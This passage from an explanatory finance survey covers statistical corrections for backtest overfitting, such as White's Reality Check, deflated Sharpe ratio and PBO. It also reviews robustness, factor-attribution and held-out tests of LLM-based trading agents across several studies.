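White's Reality Check, from 2000, tests whether the best of many strategies really beats a benchmark such as buy-and-hold. The builder calculates each strategy's average daily return above the benchmark. A program then makes an artificial history by drawing short runs of days at random from the real one, keeping all the strategies' returns for each day together. It subtracts each strategy's real average from its artificial one, so that no strategy has a true advantage, and records the highest result. If the real winner beat the benchmark by 0.04% a day, and 180 of 1,000 artificial histories produce a best result at least that high, the p-value is 18% and the win is unconvincing.

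The program draws whole days, so the artificial histories preserve the correlations between strategies. A hundred near-copies therefore count for little more than one strategy, and the builder doesn't need to estimate the number of independent trials.

White's test can miss a good strategy if the search also produced volatile, clearly bad ones. The test treats the bad strategies as if they matched the benchmark on average, so their large swings can produce the highest artificial results. Hansen's 2005 test for superior predictive ability reduces this problem by dividing each average by its standard error and limiting the influence of strategies that did much worse than the benchmark. Nikolopoulos points out that such tests still assume the researcher knows how many strategies the search covered.

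### A hundred strategies from GPT-4.1

Gencay calculated DSR and PBO for searches with the tool-based system described earlier. In the main search, GPT-4.1 wrote 100 strategies for large US stocks, guided by twenty rotating hints such as momentum, low volatility or unusual volume. The system scored each strategy on data from 2017 to 2021, and the model never saw results from 2022 to 2025. Each trade incurred a commission of 0.01%, a spread of 0.02% and a charge for market impact, and borrowing shares cost 0.5% a year.

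The winning strategy bet against recent price moves. It used the momentum indicator RSI and unusual trading volume, and re-ranked the stocks every month. Its Sharpe ratio was 1.69, compared with 1.15 for holding all the stocks in equal amounts.

Gencay plotted the best score so far against the DSR threshold after each trial. As the log grew to 102 trials, the best score climbed from −0.07 to 1.69 and the threshold climbed to 1.21. The winner finished above the threshold, but its score also had a standard error. Over five years, the shortcut gives

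(1.69 − 1.21) × √5 ≈ 1.07,

and Φ(1.07) is about 0.86, which is the DSR that Gencay reports. The winner would have needed a ratio of about 1.95 to reach 0.95.

Its Sharpe ratio in the held-out years was 0.18, with a 95% interval from −0.80 to 1.14. It returned 4.7% over the four years, while the equal holding returned 40.8%.

If all 102 strategies had been independent and without skill, the best would have reached 1.69 in only about 0.8% of searches, or 2% if we use the observed spread of scores. A DSR of 0.86 therefore does not mean that there was a 14% chance of getting such a score by luck, and an ordinary 5% test for the best of 102 would have accepted this strategy. The DSR is stricter because it requires the winner to beat the expected best score by 1.64 standard errors, which happens in only about one search in 700 when noise alone determines the scores. The stricter test gave the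 better answer here, but one strategy is not enough to show which test is better in general.

Gencay repeated the experiment in several ways. A dash means that the paper doesn't report the figure.

| Search | Trials | Best Sharpe ratio, tuning period | Its Sharpe ratio, held-out period | DSR | PBO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, stocks | 102 | 1.69 | 0.18 | 0.86 | 0.01 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, stocks | about 80 | 0.44 | −0.33 | 0.18 | 0.51 |
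| GPT-4.1, stocks, five short runs | 18 each | – | 0.59 to 0.70 | 0.15 to 0.29 | – |
| GPT-4.1, 39 funds | 20 | 0.37 | −0.23 | – | 0.80 |

Claude Sonnet 5 tried 39 distinct combinations of features, compared with 22 for GPT-4.1, but its best strategy was weaker than GPT-4.1's and lost 29% in the held-out years.

The five short runs are harder to judge because their winners all later made between 26% and 33% over four years, but none passed either the DSR or Gencay's held-out test, which requires a 95% interval entirely above zero. The standard error of a Sharpe ratio over four years is about 0.5, so a ratio of 0.65 could come from a useful strategy or a worthless one. The five results also provide much less evidence than five separate discoveries would, because all the winners traded on jumps in volatility, three were nearly identical, and all were tested on the same four years.

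The fund search used 39 exchange-traded funds covering shares, bonds, commodities and currencies. Data from 2007 to 2016 was for tuning, and data from 2017 to 2025 was for testing. The search's PBO of 0.80 indicated that the winner would probably do badly, and the winner then lost 21%. Two passive portfolios, a fund tracking the S&P 500 and an equal holding of all 39 funds, passed the held-out test, so the test did not reject everything. A portfolio with random weights also gained 23% in the held-out years, though its interval included zero.

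### Why PBO missed the collapse

The probability of backtest overfitting (PBO) was only 0.01 for the GPT-4.1 strategy that later collapsed. Gencay attributes this to PBO measuring rank rather than profit. Most of the candidates lost money, so the winner could stay above their median without earning much. In a smaller search of 21 trials, PBO was also low, at 0.11, even though the selected strategy had a Sharpe ratio of about −0.8 in both periods.

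That is probably only part of the reason. PBO rearranges the years from 2017 to 2021 and uses no data from 2022 onwards. A strategy with a ratio of 1.69 over the full five years will have made money in most halves of that period, whether it was skilful or exceptionally lucky. A low PBO therefore shows that the winner stood out consistently within the tuning period, but not that it will do so in later years, when the market may have changed.

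### What moves the threshold

The verdict on a strategy can depend on how the builder counts similar trials. By one measure mentioned earlier, Gençay's searches contained only 10 to 32 independent trials. If we put 32 trials into the DSR formula for the GPT-4.1 winner, which later failed, and keep the same spread, its DSR rises from 0.86 to 0.94. With 10 trials it rises to 0.98, which would pass comfortably.

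Reducing the count in this way can correct for the same overlap twice. In the earlier example of 100 strategies with correlations of 0.5, the correlation already makes the scores less spread out. Using the full count with this smaller spread gives the right expected best score, and a lower count would make the threshold too low. In other cases, the full count is too high. If the log contains 25 unrelated ideas, each recorded four times, the copies barely change the spread but raise the threshold by about 27%. A test that resamples the daily returns, such as White's, doesn't require choosing a count.

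Because the threshold depends on the spread of scores, running more trials can lower it. Suppose 30 trials have a standard deviation of 0.5, which gives a threshold of 1.04. The search then adds 30 strategies that all score exactly the average. The larger count would raise the threshold on its own, but the standard deviation falls to 0.35. The threshold therefore drops to 0.82, and a mediocre winner could pass.

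To test whether padding a search lowers its threshold, Gençay inserted 30 near-average trials into 12 recorded searches. The threshold fell by a median of 0.18. Setting a minimum spread in advance reduced the fall to 0.05, and a rule that the threshold may never go down prevented it. The padding was scripted, so the experiment doesn't show that a language model would do this by itself. When GPT-4.1 could see the threshold, 69% of its proposals were near-copies, compared with 65% when it couldn't, but each condition had only three runs, so the difference is weak evidence.

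Padding with terrible strategies has the opposite effect on the DSR, because it widens the spread and raises the threshold. But it lowers PBO by making the median easier to beat. Calculating both statistics makes either kind of padding easier to notice.

A more serious problem arises when the search combines lucky changes. In the earlier example of 20 worthless bets, the search reached an expected Sharpe ratio of 3.6 after 21 backtests on one year of data. With N = 21 and the theoretical spread, the threshold is 1.9, and a ratio of 3.6 gives a DSR of about 0.95. A strategy with no edge would pass about half the time, even with a complete and accurate log, because the log records only 21 trials and the search in effect chose among far more combinations. White's and Hansen's tests have the same weakness if they use only the logged strategies.

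### Running the whole search on markets without a signal

One way to allow for such a search is to repeat all of it on artificial markets where no strategy can have an edge. The best scores from these runs show how high the search can score by chance, including the effects of feedback from one trial to the next.

Nikolopoulos proposes five artificial markets, each designed to expose a different fault:

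- Pure random returns, which show the effect of selection alone.
- Returns that switch between calm and turbulent periods, which can expose a program that uses future volatility to rescale its data.
- Prices that bounce between the buying and selling quotes. They contain a pattern that nobody could trade profitably, so a consistent profit suggests that the simulator fills orders at the wrong time or price.
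- Returns driven by a common factor that earns nothing on average, which test whether the analysis mistakes exposure for alpha.
- Returns in which volatility rises and falls gradually, as it does in real markets.

The workflow fails if the winner's results on later days are too good in any of the five markets. The limit for each market is 1%, to keep the overall rate of false alarms near 5%.

The paper derives the limit from repeated runs of the workflow under examination. If that workflow leaks, the leak would raise the limit along with the scores, and only 1% of the results would exceed it. The limit should instead come from a workflow known to be clean, or from statistical theory.

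The simulations on random returns show why the later days matter. The figures below are averages of the absolute t-statistic, which normally counts as significant above 1.96.

| Strategies tried | Winner in the tuning period | Same strategy on later days | Searches with a "significant" winner in the tuning period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 5.3% |
| 10 | 1.90 | 0.81 | 40.2% |
| 100 | 2.79 | 0.82 | 99.9% |
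| 1,000 | 3.48 | 0.80 | 100% |

A larger search improved the winning strategy's score on the tuning data but not on later data. A builder can use the same kind of simulation to judge the winner of a real search, by checking whether its score falls more between tuning and later data than the winner's score does in 99% of searches on random data. The simulated search needs to match the real one in size, length of data and similarity between strategies.

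These experiments also show that the effective number of trials can understate the risk of a false discovery. Tuning 400 settings of XGBoost, another method that combines decision trees, amounted to only 2.9 independent trials by Nikolopoulos's measure. Yet 88% of those searches produced a "significant" winner in random data, compared with about 14% expected from three independent trials. This is partly because a trading rule can turn very similar forecasts into quite different trades. Two forecasts that differ slightly can fall on opposite sides of the level that triggers a purchase, so only one version buys.

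Repeating an LLM search 1,000 times on each of five markets would cost about $9,000 with GPT-4.1, at Gençay's price of $1.80 per search of 100 candidates. Twenty repetitions would be enough to reveal a procedure that usually finds large profits in noise, but too few to estimate a 1% limit.

If a builder keeps changing the workflow until it passes on the five artificial markets, the workflow may end up fitted to those markets. Nikolopoulos suggests drawing the markets' settings from a range and keeping some of the draws private for the final check. A language model may also behave differently on artificial data, for instance because its knowledge of real companies no longer helps, so the simulated search may not exactly match the real one.

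### Real strategies that a strict test rejects

Every correction that rejects lucky strategies also rejects some good ones. Suppose a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 1 is found among 100 trials on five years of data, and the spread of scores is what noise would produce. The strategy then needs a measured ratio of 1.87 to reach a deflated Sharpe ratio (DSR) of 0.95, and it has about a 3% chance of doing so. An ordinary 5% test for the best of 100 requires 1.47, which the strategy would reach 15% of the time. Even with a true ratio of 2, it would pass the DSR test only 62% of the time.

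Rare signals are especially hard to confirm. Nikolopoulos simulated ten years of a market in which a quarter of any unusually large daily move carried over into the next day. The later data confirmed the pattern in every simulation when "unusually large" meant more than one standard deviation, but in only 6.5% of simulations when it meant more than three, barely above the 5% expected from pure noise. An agent that trades only after crashes or takeover bids faces the same difficulty.

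Gençay's follow-up study does not measure this drawback. It put the threshold inside the search, so the system reported a strategy only if its score was above the threshold both when the model proposed it and at the end. This rule is looser than requiring a DSR of 0.95, and the original GPT-4.1 winner would have passed it. Even so, 36 of 37 searches with the rule reported no discovery, while all 16 searches without it reported one. The one accepted strategy had a held-out Sharpe ratio of 0.58, with an interval from −0.29 to 1.54.

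Every strategy selected in the 53 searches had a held-out interval that included zero. This is consistent with the rejections but gives them little support, because the intervals typically extended 0.9 on each side and could rule out only large edges. The experiments also couldn't test for wrongful rejections, because they included no strategy with a known edge.

Financial economists have a similar dispute about published predictors of stock returns, and *Backtesting*, by Harvey and Liu, explains the case for stricter standards. A t-statistic of 2.0 is persuasive for a single test, but someone who tries 100 variables should expect a few to reach it by chance. A 2013 version of the paper, Harvey (2013), proposes a "haircut", which reduces a reported Sharpe ratio to account for the number of tests. For example, a ratio of 0.95 over ten years has a t-statistic of 3.0 and a p-value of 0.27%.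 The simplest correction multiplies the p-value by the number of tests. With 100 tests, the p-value rises to 27%, which corresponds to a t-statistic of 1.1 and a Sharpe ratio of 0.35, a haircut of 63%.

Harvey and colleagues argued in 2016 that most claimed predictors fail once the standard of evidence accounts for all the searching behind them. Hou and colleagues found in 2020 that many published patterns did not replicate under more robust tests. Jensen and colleagues, however, concluded in 2023 that research on these predictors largely holds up, both in the original data and outside it, if the analysis uses suitable benchmarks and accounts for correlations between predictors.

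Much of the disagreement is about how many tests to count and how to treat related findings. Nobody knows how many failed predictors researchers left unpublished, so anyone applying a correction has to guess the number of tests. Researchers also disagree about whether similar predictors should count against each other or support each other. If five versions of a momentum rule work in several countries, a correction that treats them as five separate tests makes each one harder to accept, even though their agreement may be evidence for the rule. An automated search has an exact log of its own trials, but researchers must still decide how to treat related findings.

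*Report2Alpha-Bench* (Zhang, Yang and Meng, 2026) also provides evidence that LLM searches sometimes find signals that last. It gave four models seven research reports from Chinese brokers. Over seven rounds, each model wrote programs to rank stocks and improved them using results from 2022 and 2023. A fixed rule then chose a group of programs with low correlations to each other, using only data from those two years. After returns from common investment styles were removed, 19 of the 28 groups passed a test of practical usefulness on 2024 and 2025 data. Their average score was 48.4 out of 100, against 25.4 for programs from the first round alone.

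This doesn't directly contradict Gencay's results. The models had 1,454 data fields, including prices by the minute, while Gencay's had a short list of features based on daily prices and volumes. Different signals can also pass as a group when each is too weak to pass alone. But the test years probably precede the models' training cutoffs, so remembering those years may have helped them.

The four models' programs looked about equally good in the tuning years, but their average test scores ranged from 26.2 for Muse Spark 1.3 to 74.7 for GPT-6.1 Sol. The better models proposed more varied ideas in each round. A correction that uses only the number of trials and their tuning scores would have had little basis for distinguishing these searches.

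## Testing the agent in other markets, with other seeds and against random choices

A builder can rerun the winning version with one thing changed at a time to check whether its good score came from a rising market, one lucky run or unrealistically low costs. Correcting for the number of trials doesn't test these explanations, only whether a lucky search could account for the score.

| What the builder changes | Failure it can expose |
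|---|---|
| Market period | The agent suits only one market regime |
| Assets | The profit comes from a few stocks, often famous winners |
| Random seed | The score came from one lucky run |
| Wording of the prompt, or a setting such as a stop-loss | The version fits particular dates |
| Trading costs and speed of execution | The profit depends on cheap, instant trades |
| Inputs, removed or swapped | The agent gains nothing from information it is supposed to use |
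| The agent's choices, replaced at random | A gain from the market or a sector looks like skill at picking stocks |

### Published agents over twenty years

Early papers on LLM trading agents used short tests on a few well-known stocks. FinMem traded five stocks for six months, FinAgent six stocks for six months, FinCon eight stocks for eight months, and TradingAgents three stocks for three months. In *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, Li, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a longer test called FINSABER and reran FinMem and FinAgent on it, since their code was public.

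The researchers first repeated a published test on Tesla, Netflix, Amazon and Microsoft from October 2022 to April 2023. They then tested the agents on data from 2004 to 2024, using companies that were in the S&P 500 at the start of each year, including some that later left the market. One selection method picked five stocks at random each year. Others picked recent winners, the least volatile stocks, or those chosen by FinCon's selection rule. Each method covered between 63 and 91 companies, and together they covered more than 100.

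The table gives yearly Sharpe ratios. The first two rows are averages over the four stocks, and the last two combine several ways of selecting stocks.

| Test | FinMem | FinAgent | Buy-and-hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original six months, as published | 1.59 | – | 0.37 |
| Original six months, rerun with GPT-4o-mini | 0.59 | – | 0.37 |
| 2004–2024, random stocks | −0.25 | 0.09 | 0.32 |
| 2004–2024, recent winners | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.38 |
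| Years when the S&P 500 rose at least 20% | −0.19 | 0.12 | 0.61 |
| Years when it fell at least 20% | −0.97 | −0.38 | −0.28 |

More than half of FinMem's decline appeared before Li and colleagues changed the period or the stocks, so that part must have come from the model, the settings or random variation between runs. With GPT-4o instead of GPT-4o-mini, the average over the same six months was only 0.28.

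Li and colleagues also report that a test window two months longer turned FinMem's return on Microsoft from +23% to −22%. The longer window can't be the whole explanation. Falling from +23% to −22% would require a drawdown of 37%, but the longer test's maximum drawdown was 29%. The two runs, which come from different papers, must therefore have diverged during the first six months. The reversal is still a good reason to distrust a single short test, but it doesn't show the effect of the two extra months.

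The twenty-year results are stronger evidence. Buy-and-hold beat both agents by a statistically significant margin on random stocks, recent winners and low-volatility stocks. FinAgent did earn more than buy-and-hold on recent winners, 14.0% a year against 9.9%, but its Sharpe ratio was lower and its alpha was not significant. The models may have memorized some of these years, which would normally have improved their results. But GPT-4o-mini is a small, older model, so the results are weak evidence about agents built on current ones.

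Li and colleagues conclude that the agents were too cautious in rising markets and too aggressive in falling ones. The Sharpe ratios alone can't establish this, because halving every position leaves the ratio unchanged. The agents' market exposure is better evidence of caution. It ranged from 0.20 to 0.76, compared with 1 for a full holding of the market.

The claim about falling markets has less support. A year counted as falling only if the S&P 500 lost at least 20%. 2022 just missed that threshold, so the result seems to depend on 2008. Li and colleagues also ran FinAgent with its trader preference set to "aggressive", which may explain some of its behaviour.

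### Six models in three markets

Wang's benchmark, a more recent comparison, contains 91 runs of six small and mid-size models: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Llama 3.2 3B and three Claude models. Each run covers one of three periods, with company names and dates either shown or hidden. The table uses the runs with hidden names. The trend rule is a textbook strategy based on moving averages.

| Period | S&P 500 fund | Range of the six models' average returns | Trend rule | Agents' average share in stocks |
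|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026, rising | +12.1% | −0.6% to +8.1% | +19.0% | 57% |
| 2022, slow fall | −18.6% | −8.4% to +1.4% | −5.9% | 44% |
| 2020, crash and rebound | +17.2% | +0.9% to +25.4% | +67.4% | 49% |

All six models beat the market in 2022, but only Claude Sonnet 4.6 did in 2020 and none did in 2026. A test on 2022 alone would therefore have been misleading. The agents did well that year mainly because they held a lot of cash.

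Their timing in 2020 was poor, which an average over the year would not show. They had 69% of their money in stocks at the February peak, 14% at the March low and only 42% at the end of June, after most of the rebound.

### How much a rerun changes

Wang found that two runs of the same model with different seeds in the same period ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. The average returns of the best and worst models of 2026 were 8.7 points apart.

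That 8.7-point gap may be entirely due to luck. If returns are normally distributed across runs, an average difference of 5.2 points between runs implies a standard deviation of about 4.6. With one run each, the expected gap between the best and worst of six equally good models would then be about 12 points. Three of the six averages combine several runs, which lowers the expected gap to roughly 9. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 3 points between two models, a builder would need about 37 runs of each.

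In this benchmark the seed determines the codes that replace company names, but those codes don't seem to cause most of the variation, since reruns with the same seed on slightly different versions of the program differed by 5.4 points. Language models' decisions can also vary when the input stays the same. Ren and colleagues describe an experiment with more than 4,700 such reruns of finance tasks, where leading models repeated their decisions between 50% and 96% of the time.

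The same problem affects agents that build forecasting models. Bencsik and colleagues found that on seven of their ten prompts, the choice of language model explained less than half of the variation between runs.

More seeds reduce this noise but not the uncertainty from testing on one stretch of market history. *EvolveTrade* (2026) ran an unchanging agent three times in each of three months of 2025. Its average Sharpe ratio was 1.55 in one month, −1.66 in another and 5.88 in the third, while the standard deviation between reruns in the same month was at most 0.63. Someone who saw only the reruns from the third month might think the agent was excellent and reliable. An annualized Sharpe ratio estimated from a single month has a standard error of about 3.5.

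### Splitting a return into exposure and alpha

To separate exposure from alpha, Wang fits this regression to the agent's daily returns above Treasury bills:

excess return = α + β₁ × market + β₂ × size + β₃ × growth + β₄ × momentum + error.

The market factor is the S&P 500 fund's return minus that of Treasury bills. The size factor is the return of small companies minus the fund's, and the growth factor is the Nasdaq 100's return minus the fund's. The momentum factor is the return of the benchmark's recent winners minus that of its recent losers. Multiplying each β by its factor's average return gives the part of the return that came from that exposure, and α is the rest.

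Suppose an agent has a market coefficient of 0.5, a growth coefficient of −0.2 and zero for the other two. Over the year, the market earns 10% above bills and the Nasdaq 100 beats the S&P 500 by 5%. The exposures should then earn 0.5 × 10% − 0.2 × 5% = 4%. If the agent earned 5% above bills, its alpha is 1%.

Across the 91 runs, exposures made up a median of 78% of the return, counting the size of each part regardless of sign. In the example, the exposures contribute 5 + 1 = 6 and alpha contributes 1, so the exposure share is 6/7, or 86%.

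None of the 91 runs had a significant alpha. By itself this is weak evidence that the agents had no true alpha, because the typical standard error was 7.2% a year. An agent with a true alpha of 5% would get a significant result only about one time in ten. A 5% test should produce four or five false positives in 91 runs, so finding none is slightly surprising. This may be because the runs are closely related or because the standard errors are somewhat too large.

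The average alpha is more informative. It was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%, so the average for these agents in these periods is very unlikely to be much above zero, though a particular model's alpha could be.

Alpha in this regression also includes market timing, because the coefficients stay fixed for the whole period. If an agent is fully invested while the market rises 10%, then holds cash while it falls 10%, its average exposure is about 0.5 and the market's total return is about zero. Its estimated alpha is therefore about 10%, even if it held only an index fund. Conversely, agents that sold near the low in 2020 and bought back late would have a negative alpha even if they picked stocks well.

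Zhu and colleagues avoid this by calculating exposures from each day's holdings. Every day, they regress the returns of all available stocks on nine characteristics known beforehand, such as momentum and volatility, and apply the results to the agent's portfolio that day. The part of the portfolio's return that neither the market nor the characteristics explain is the return from stock selection.

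They tested ten leading models on large Chinese stocks from January 2024 to April 2026, with names and dates hidden. Five beat the index, which gained 36.9%, and the best returned 85.3%. Yet nine of the ten had negative returns from stock selection, from −0.7% to −77.8% over the whole period, while Claude Opus 4.7 had a return of +0.2%. Every agent earned between 11% and 30% from its exposure to investment styles.

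Zhu and colleagues argue that ranking by selection gives a very different order from ranking by return. GPT-5.5, for example, came second by return and sixth by selection. But their return ranking uses the median across seeds, while their selection ranking uses the average. If we use averages for both, the two rankings have the same top four models and the same bottom four in the same order. Raw returns were therefore a reasonable way to compare the agents with each other, but a bad way to judge whether any could pick stocks.

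### Replacing the agent's choices at random

A year of returns is one result, but an agent may make hundreds of trades in that year. Wang compared these trades with random ones as follows:

1. For each purchase or sale, calculate how much the stock beat the S&P 500 fund over the next five trading days. A purchase gets credit for a gain, and a sale for a loss it avoided. Average the results over the run.
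2. Replace the stock in every trade with a random other stock from the same sector. Keep the date and whether it was a purchase or a sale.
3. Calculate the new average, and repeat 1,000 times.
4. Find the percentage of random versions that the agent beat. An agent without skill should score 50 on average.

The agents averaged 54. If the 91 runs were independent, the standard error of their average would be 3 points, so 54 is consistent with chance. Seven runs scored above 95 and six below 5, compared with the four or five expected by chance at each end.

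A second test kept each day's position sizes but replaced the stocks, 200 times per run. The agents' total returns averaged the 48th percentile against stocks from the same sector and the 55th against stocks from any sector. The agents may have gained a little from choosing sectors but gained nothing from choosing stocks within them.

Random substitutes are a fairer comparison than the index because they come from the same hindsight-chosen list as the agent's own stocks. Over the three periods, an equal-weighted portfolio of that list beat the index fund by roughly 0.2% per five trading days. The stocks the agents bought beat the fund by 0.18%, about the same as the list's average, and the stocks they sold beat it by 0.32%. Wang concludes that the agents sold too early, but much of the 0.32% also reflects the whole list's lead over the fund.

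The swap test keeps the date of every trade, so it doesn't measure skill at moving into stocks before a rise. It also doesn't separate skill from look-ahead, because an agent that could see tomorrow's prices would beat nearly all the random versions.

### Removing the news

Wang tested whether an agent profits from reading headlines by running GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash without any news, and again with each company's headlines moved to a different company. In both tests, the models still received prices, indicators and account information.

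Without news, the return changed by −0.3 percentage points on average over 18 pairs of runs, with a 95% interval from −3.4 to +2.7. With the wrong company's news, it changed by −2.2 points, with an interval from −5.3 to +1.1. Neither experiment found a useful benefit, but the intervals are too wide to rule one out.

In the ordinary runs, the agents gave news as the reason for 29% of their trades. All five models that traded regularly were more likely to buy a stock with a high news score, which measures how positive its recent headlines are. But the score's rank correlation with returns over the next five days was only 0.004, so a builder who read the agents' explanations would have overestimated the value of the news.

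Headlines may have reduced risk slightly. The worst five-day loss was 0.8 points larger without them, and the interval for that difference excluded zero. But this was one of seven risk measures, and giving the agents the wrong company's headlines did not make it measurably worse, so the agents did not seem to benefit from the content of each company's news.

### How one sentence can win in one market and lose in another

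Wang's single-sentence cash rule, described earlier, cut the share of the account in stocks by 30.3 percentage points. If the stocks move with the index, that raises the account's return by about 5.6 points in a year when the market falls 18.6%, and lowers it by about 5.2 points in a year when the market rises 17.2%. Tuning would therefore keep the rule if it used the first year and remove it if it used the second, although the agent's ability to choose stocks would be the same in both cases.

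Wang doesn't report how that sentence affected returns in each year, but does report this for three similar changes. The four risk rules in the table include the cash sentence, and the two cash floors apply in all conditions. Each figure is the percentage-point change in return compared with the ordinary prompt.

| Change to the prompt | 2022 | 2020 | Average over all three periods |
|---|---|---|---|
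| Four risk rules | +12.6 | −25.5 | −7.5 |
| Always at least 30% cash | +11.9 | −21.4 | −4.2 |
| Always at least 50% cash | +24.3 | −24.8 | +0.1 |

These effects are larger than the simple calculation gives, probably because this experiment used nine large stocks and index funds that moved more than the market. Each single-year figure comes from only two pairs of runs, but the difference between 2022 and 2020 is very large.

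In Wang's earlier pilot, the same four rules raised returns by an average of 7.3 points (95% interval −0.7 to 14.5), which could easily have misled a builder. The later experiment used the same periods and assets, but it tested only one of the pilot's three models and ran two seeds instead of one. This time the average change was −7.5 points (95% interval −23.1 to 6.2). The intervals overlap, so the difference between the two results could be due to chance.

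The experiment shows how much the choice of period can affect which prompt performs best. It doesn't measure how much an actual search would overfit, because Wang did not tune these agents on the three periods.

A builder can guard against this mistake by comparing versions at the same average exposure. If one version holds 80% in stocks and the other 50%, the builder should compare the second with a mixture of five-eighths of the first and three-eighths cash. If the second does no better than the mixture, it has only reduced exposure. An average over several periods isn't enough, because the 50% cash floor looks harmless in the last column even though it gained or lost more than 24 points in a year.

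### Small changes to prompts and settings

A good strategy should usually perform about as well after a small change to its settings. Suppose a search chooses a stop-loss of 8%, which has a Sharpe ratio of 1.6 over one year, while stop-losses of 7% and 9% have ratios of 0.7 and 0.6. The three versions hold nearly the same positions, so their returns are highly correlated. If the correlation is 0.95, the difference between two of their ratios has a standard error of about 0.32 (√(2 × 0.05)). The drop from 1.6 to 0.7 is almost three times that. The 8% setting probably avoided a sale on one or two days.

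The test is less reliable when results are stable across settings, because stability doesn't show that a strategy will work in another year. A strategy that just holds Nvidia through a year in which the stock doubles will look good with almost any stop-loss.

The result of changing a prompt's wording is harder to interpret because the model's answers vary even when the prompt stays the same. A builder needs several runs of each wording to separate its effect from this variation, and even then the comparison may be too noisy to be conclusive. When Wang showed GPT-5.6 Luna six headlines per stock instead of three, the return changed by −1.3 points over six pairs of runs, with a 95% interval from −12.7 to +7.0.

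Errors in the inputs can have larger effects. Ren and colleagues describe TradeTrap, a test that alters one component of an agent at a time, such as its record of its positions. Small errors in a single component led to extremely concentrated portfolios and large drawdowns without triggering the risk controls. In another study they cite, altering headlines on a single day reduced annual returns by 3.67 points on average and by up to 17.70. A backtest with clean data would not reveal this weakness.

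### Higher costs and slower trades

Higher trading costs reduce returns and can change which version is best. Suppose that each year version A makes 30% before costs and trades 40 times the account's value, while version B makes 22% and trades 5 times its value. At a cost of 0.1% per dollar traded, A earns 26% and B earns 21.5%. At 0.3%, A earns 18% and B earns 20.5%.

*How Execution Assumptions Change Short-Horizon Sharpe Rankings* (Xue, 2026) tested twelve strategies, five of which used signals from LLMs, on the same computer-generated prices under six sets of assumptions about costs and execution. In the easiest case, every order filled immediately at the closing price with small costs. In the default case, orders waited one trading step, and the simulator added charges for market impact and for how widely prices moved during the step.

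Xue compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and about 0 if they are unrelated. Between the easiest and default assumptions, τ was 0.82 in calm markets and 0.21 in volatile ones. This means that about 60 of the 66 possible pairs among the twelve strategies kept their order in calm markets, but only about 40 did in volatile ones. In volatile markets, the top five strategies were all classical rules under the easiest assumptions, but four of the top five used LLMs under the default assumptions.

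That doesn't show that the LLM strategies were better. Most of the scores were close together, and each run had only two assets and 12 decisions. With ten assets and eleven of the strategies, τ in volatile markets rose to 0.85. The Sharpe ratio also exaggerated the change, because one delayed trade can greatly alter a standard deviation estimated from 12 returns. Ranking by total return instead of the Sharpe ratio raised τ from 0.21 to 0.70. In a separate check on real prices with the seven classical strategies, τ ranged from 0.71 to 0.90.

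Xue recommends rerunning all the strategies under different assumptions instead of subtracting an estimated cost from each score. This advice seems right, even though the most dramatic result comes from an extreme setting. A strategy's own costs and share of completed orders explained less than 2% of the variation in how its rank changed. Subtracting a fee also doesn't account for the effects of a delay, which gives the agent a different day's return and leaves it with different holdings when it makes its next decision.

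### Markets that never happened and checks that become targets

Historical tests cover few kinds of market. Only one of FINSABER's twenty years seems to have met its definition of a bear market. Zhu and colleagues compared masked and named trading in ten short windows, only one of which had a clear fall, of 6.5%. Wang's three periods are more varied, but the training data of all six models extends past 2022, so the models may have memorized two of the three. None of these tests shows what an agent would do in a long decline unlike any in its data.

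Generated markets can fill some gaps, and a model can't have memorized them. Xue's volatile market has larger price movements and a weaker trend, and another version adds sudden jumps. But a generated market contains only what its designer puts in. If the designer assumes that an agent can always sell at close to the last price, the test won't show what happens when buyers disappear.

Like held-out periods, these checks lose their value if the builder uses them to choose the agent. If a version without skill has an even chance of beating its benchmark in each of three unrelated markets, it will pass all three one time in eight. In a search of 100 such versions, 12 or 13 should look robust.

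Other checks can become targets in the same way. A search that rewards a high score against random stocks may select a prompt that favours the companies that beat their sectors in the test periods, and one that rewards stable results across settings may select an agent that hardly trades. A builder can reduce this risk by writing down the checks and pass marks in advance, applying them only to the version already chosen, and treating any later change as a new trial.

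## Running the final test on held-out data and live markets

For the final test, the builder stops changing the agent and runs it on days that had no influence on its design. These can be a held-out stretch of history or, in a forward test, market days that come after the design is final. Most such tests are too short to confirm a modest edge, but they can show that an apparent edge is false.

### How long a test must be

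By the 1/√Y rule, a Sharpe ratio measured over Y years has a t-statistic of

t ≈ Sharpe ratio × √Y.

Researchers usually ask for a t-statistic of at least 2. A strategy with a true ratio of 0.6 needs (2/0.6)², or about 11 years, for its expected t-statistic to reach 2, and it then has only a 50% chance of passing. An 80% chance requires an expected t-statistic of about 2.84, which takes 22 years.

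| True Sharpe ratio | Test length for an even chance of t ≥ 2 | For an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 11 years | 22 years |
| 1 | 4 years | 8 years |
| 2 | 1 year | 2 years |
| 4 | 3 months | 6 months |

Gencay likewise concludes that confirming a moderate edge in a slow-trading strategy takes decades of held-out data or a large number of separate bets. If an agent has a ratio of 0.6 in each of four uncorrelated markets, trading all four at once gives a combined ratio of 0.6 × √4 = 1.2, and the test needs less than three years of data instead of 11. If returns in the four markets have correlations of 0.5, the combined ratio is only 0.76 and the test needs about seven years.

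An 11-year forward test would run through many language models, because builders replace them much more often than that. It would therefore test how the builder chooses and updates agents more than any single agent.

### What a short test can show

A short test can refute a backtest with extremely high returns for its risk. For example, if an agent has a ratio of 4 in a long backtest and then 0 over six months of testing, the gap is nearly three times the standard error of 1.4.

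A live test can also check the simulator, because each order gives an actual cost to compare with the simulated one. Suppose an agent places 200 orders and pays on average 0.08% more than the simulator predicted, with a standard deviation of 0.3%. The standard error is about 0.02%, so the builder can tell within weeks that the backtest underestimated costs.

Agents' habits become visible even sooner. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* describes a platform called DXAP, where the prompt displayed nine contracts: the three biggest gainers, the three biggest losers and the three most traded. Those contracts accounted for 46.5% of the agents' new positions, compared with 8.9% if the agents had chosen at random. DX Research Group, which built the platform, points out that a builder can measure such a ratio within a day because it doesn't depend on later prices, whereas profits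 take weeks to assess.

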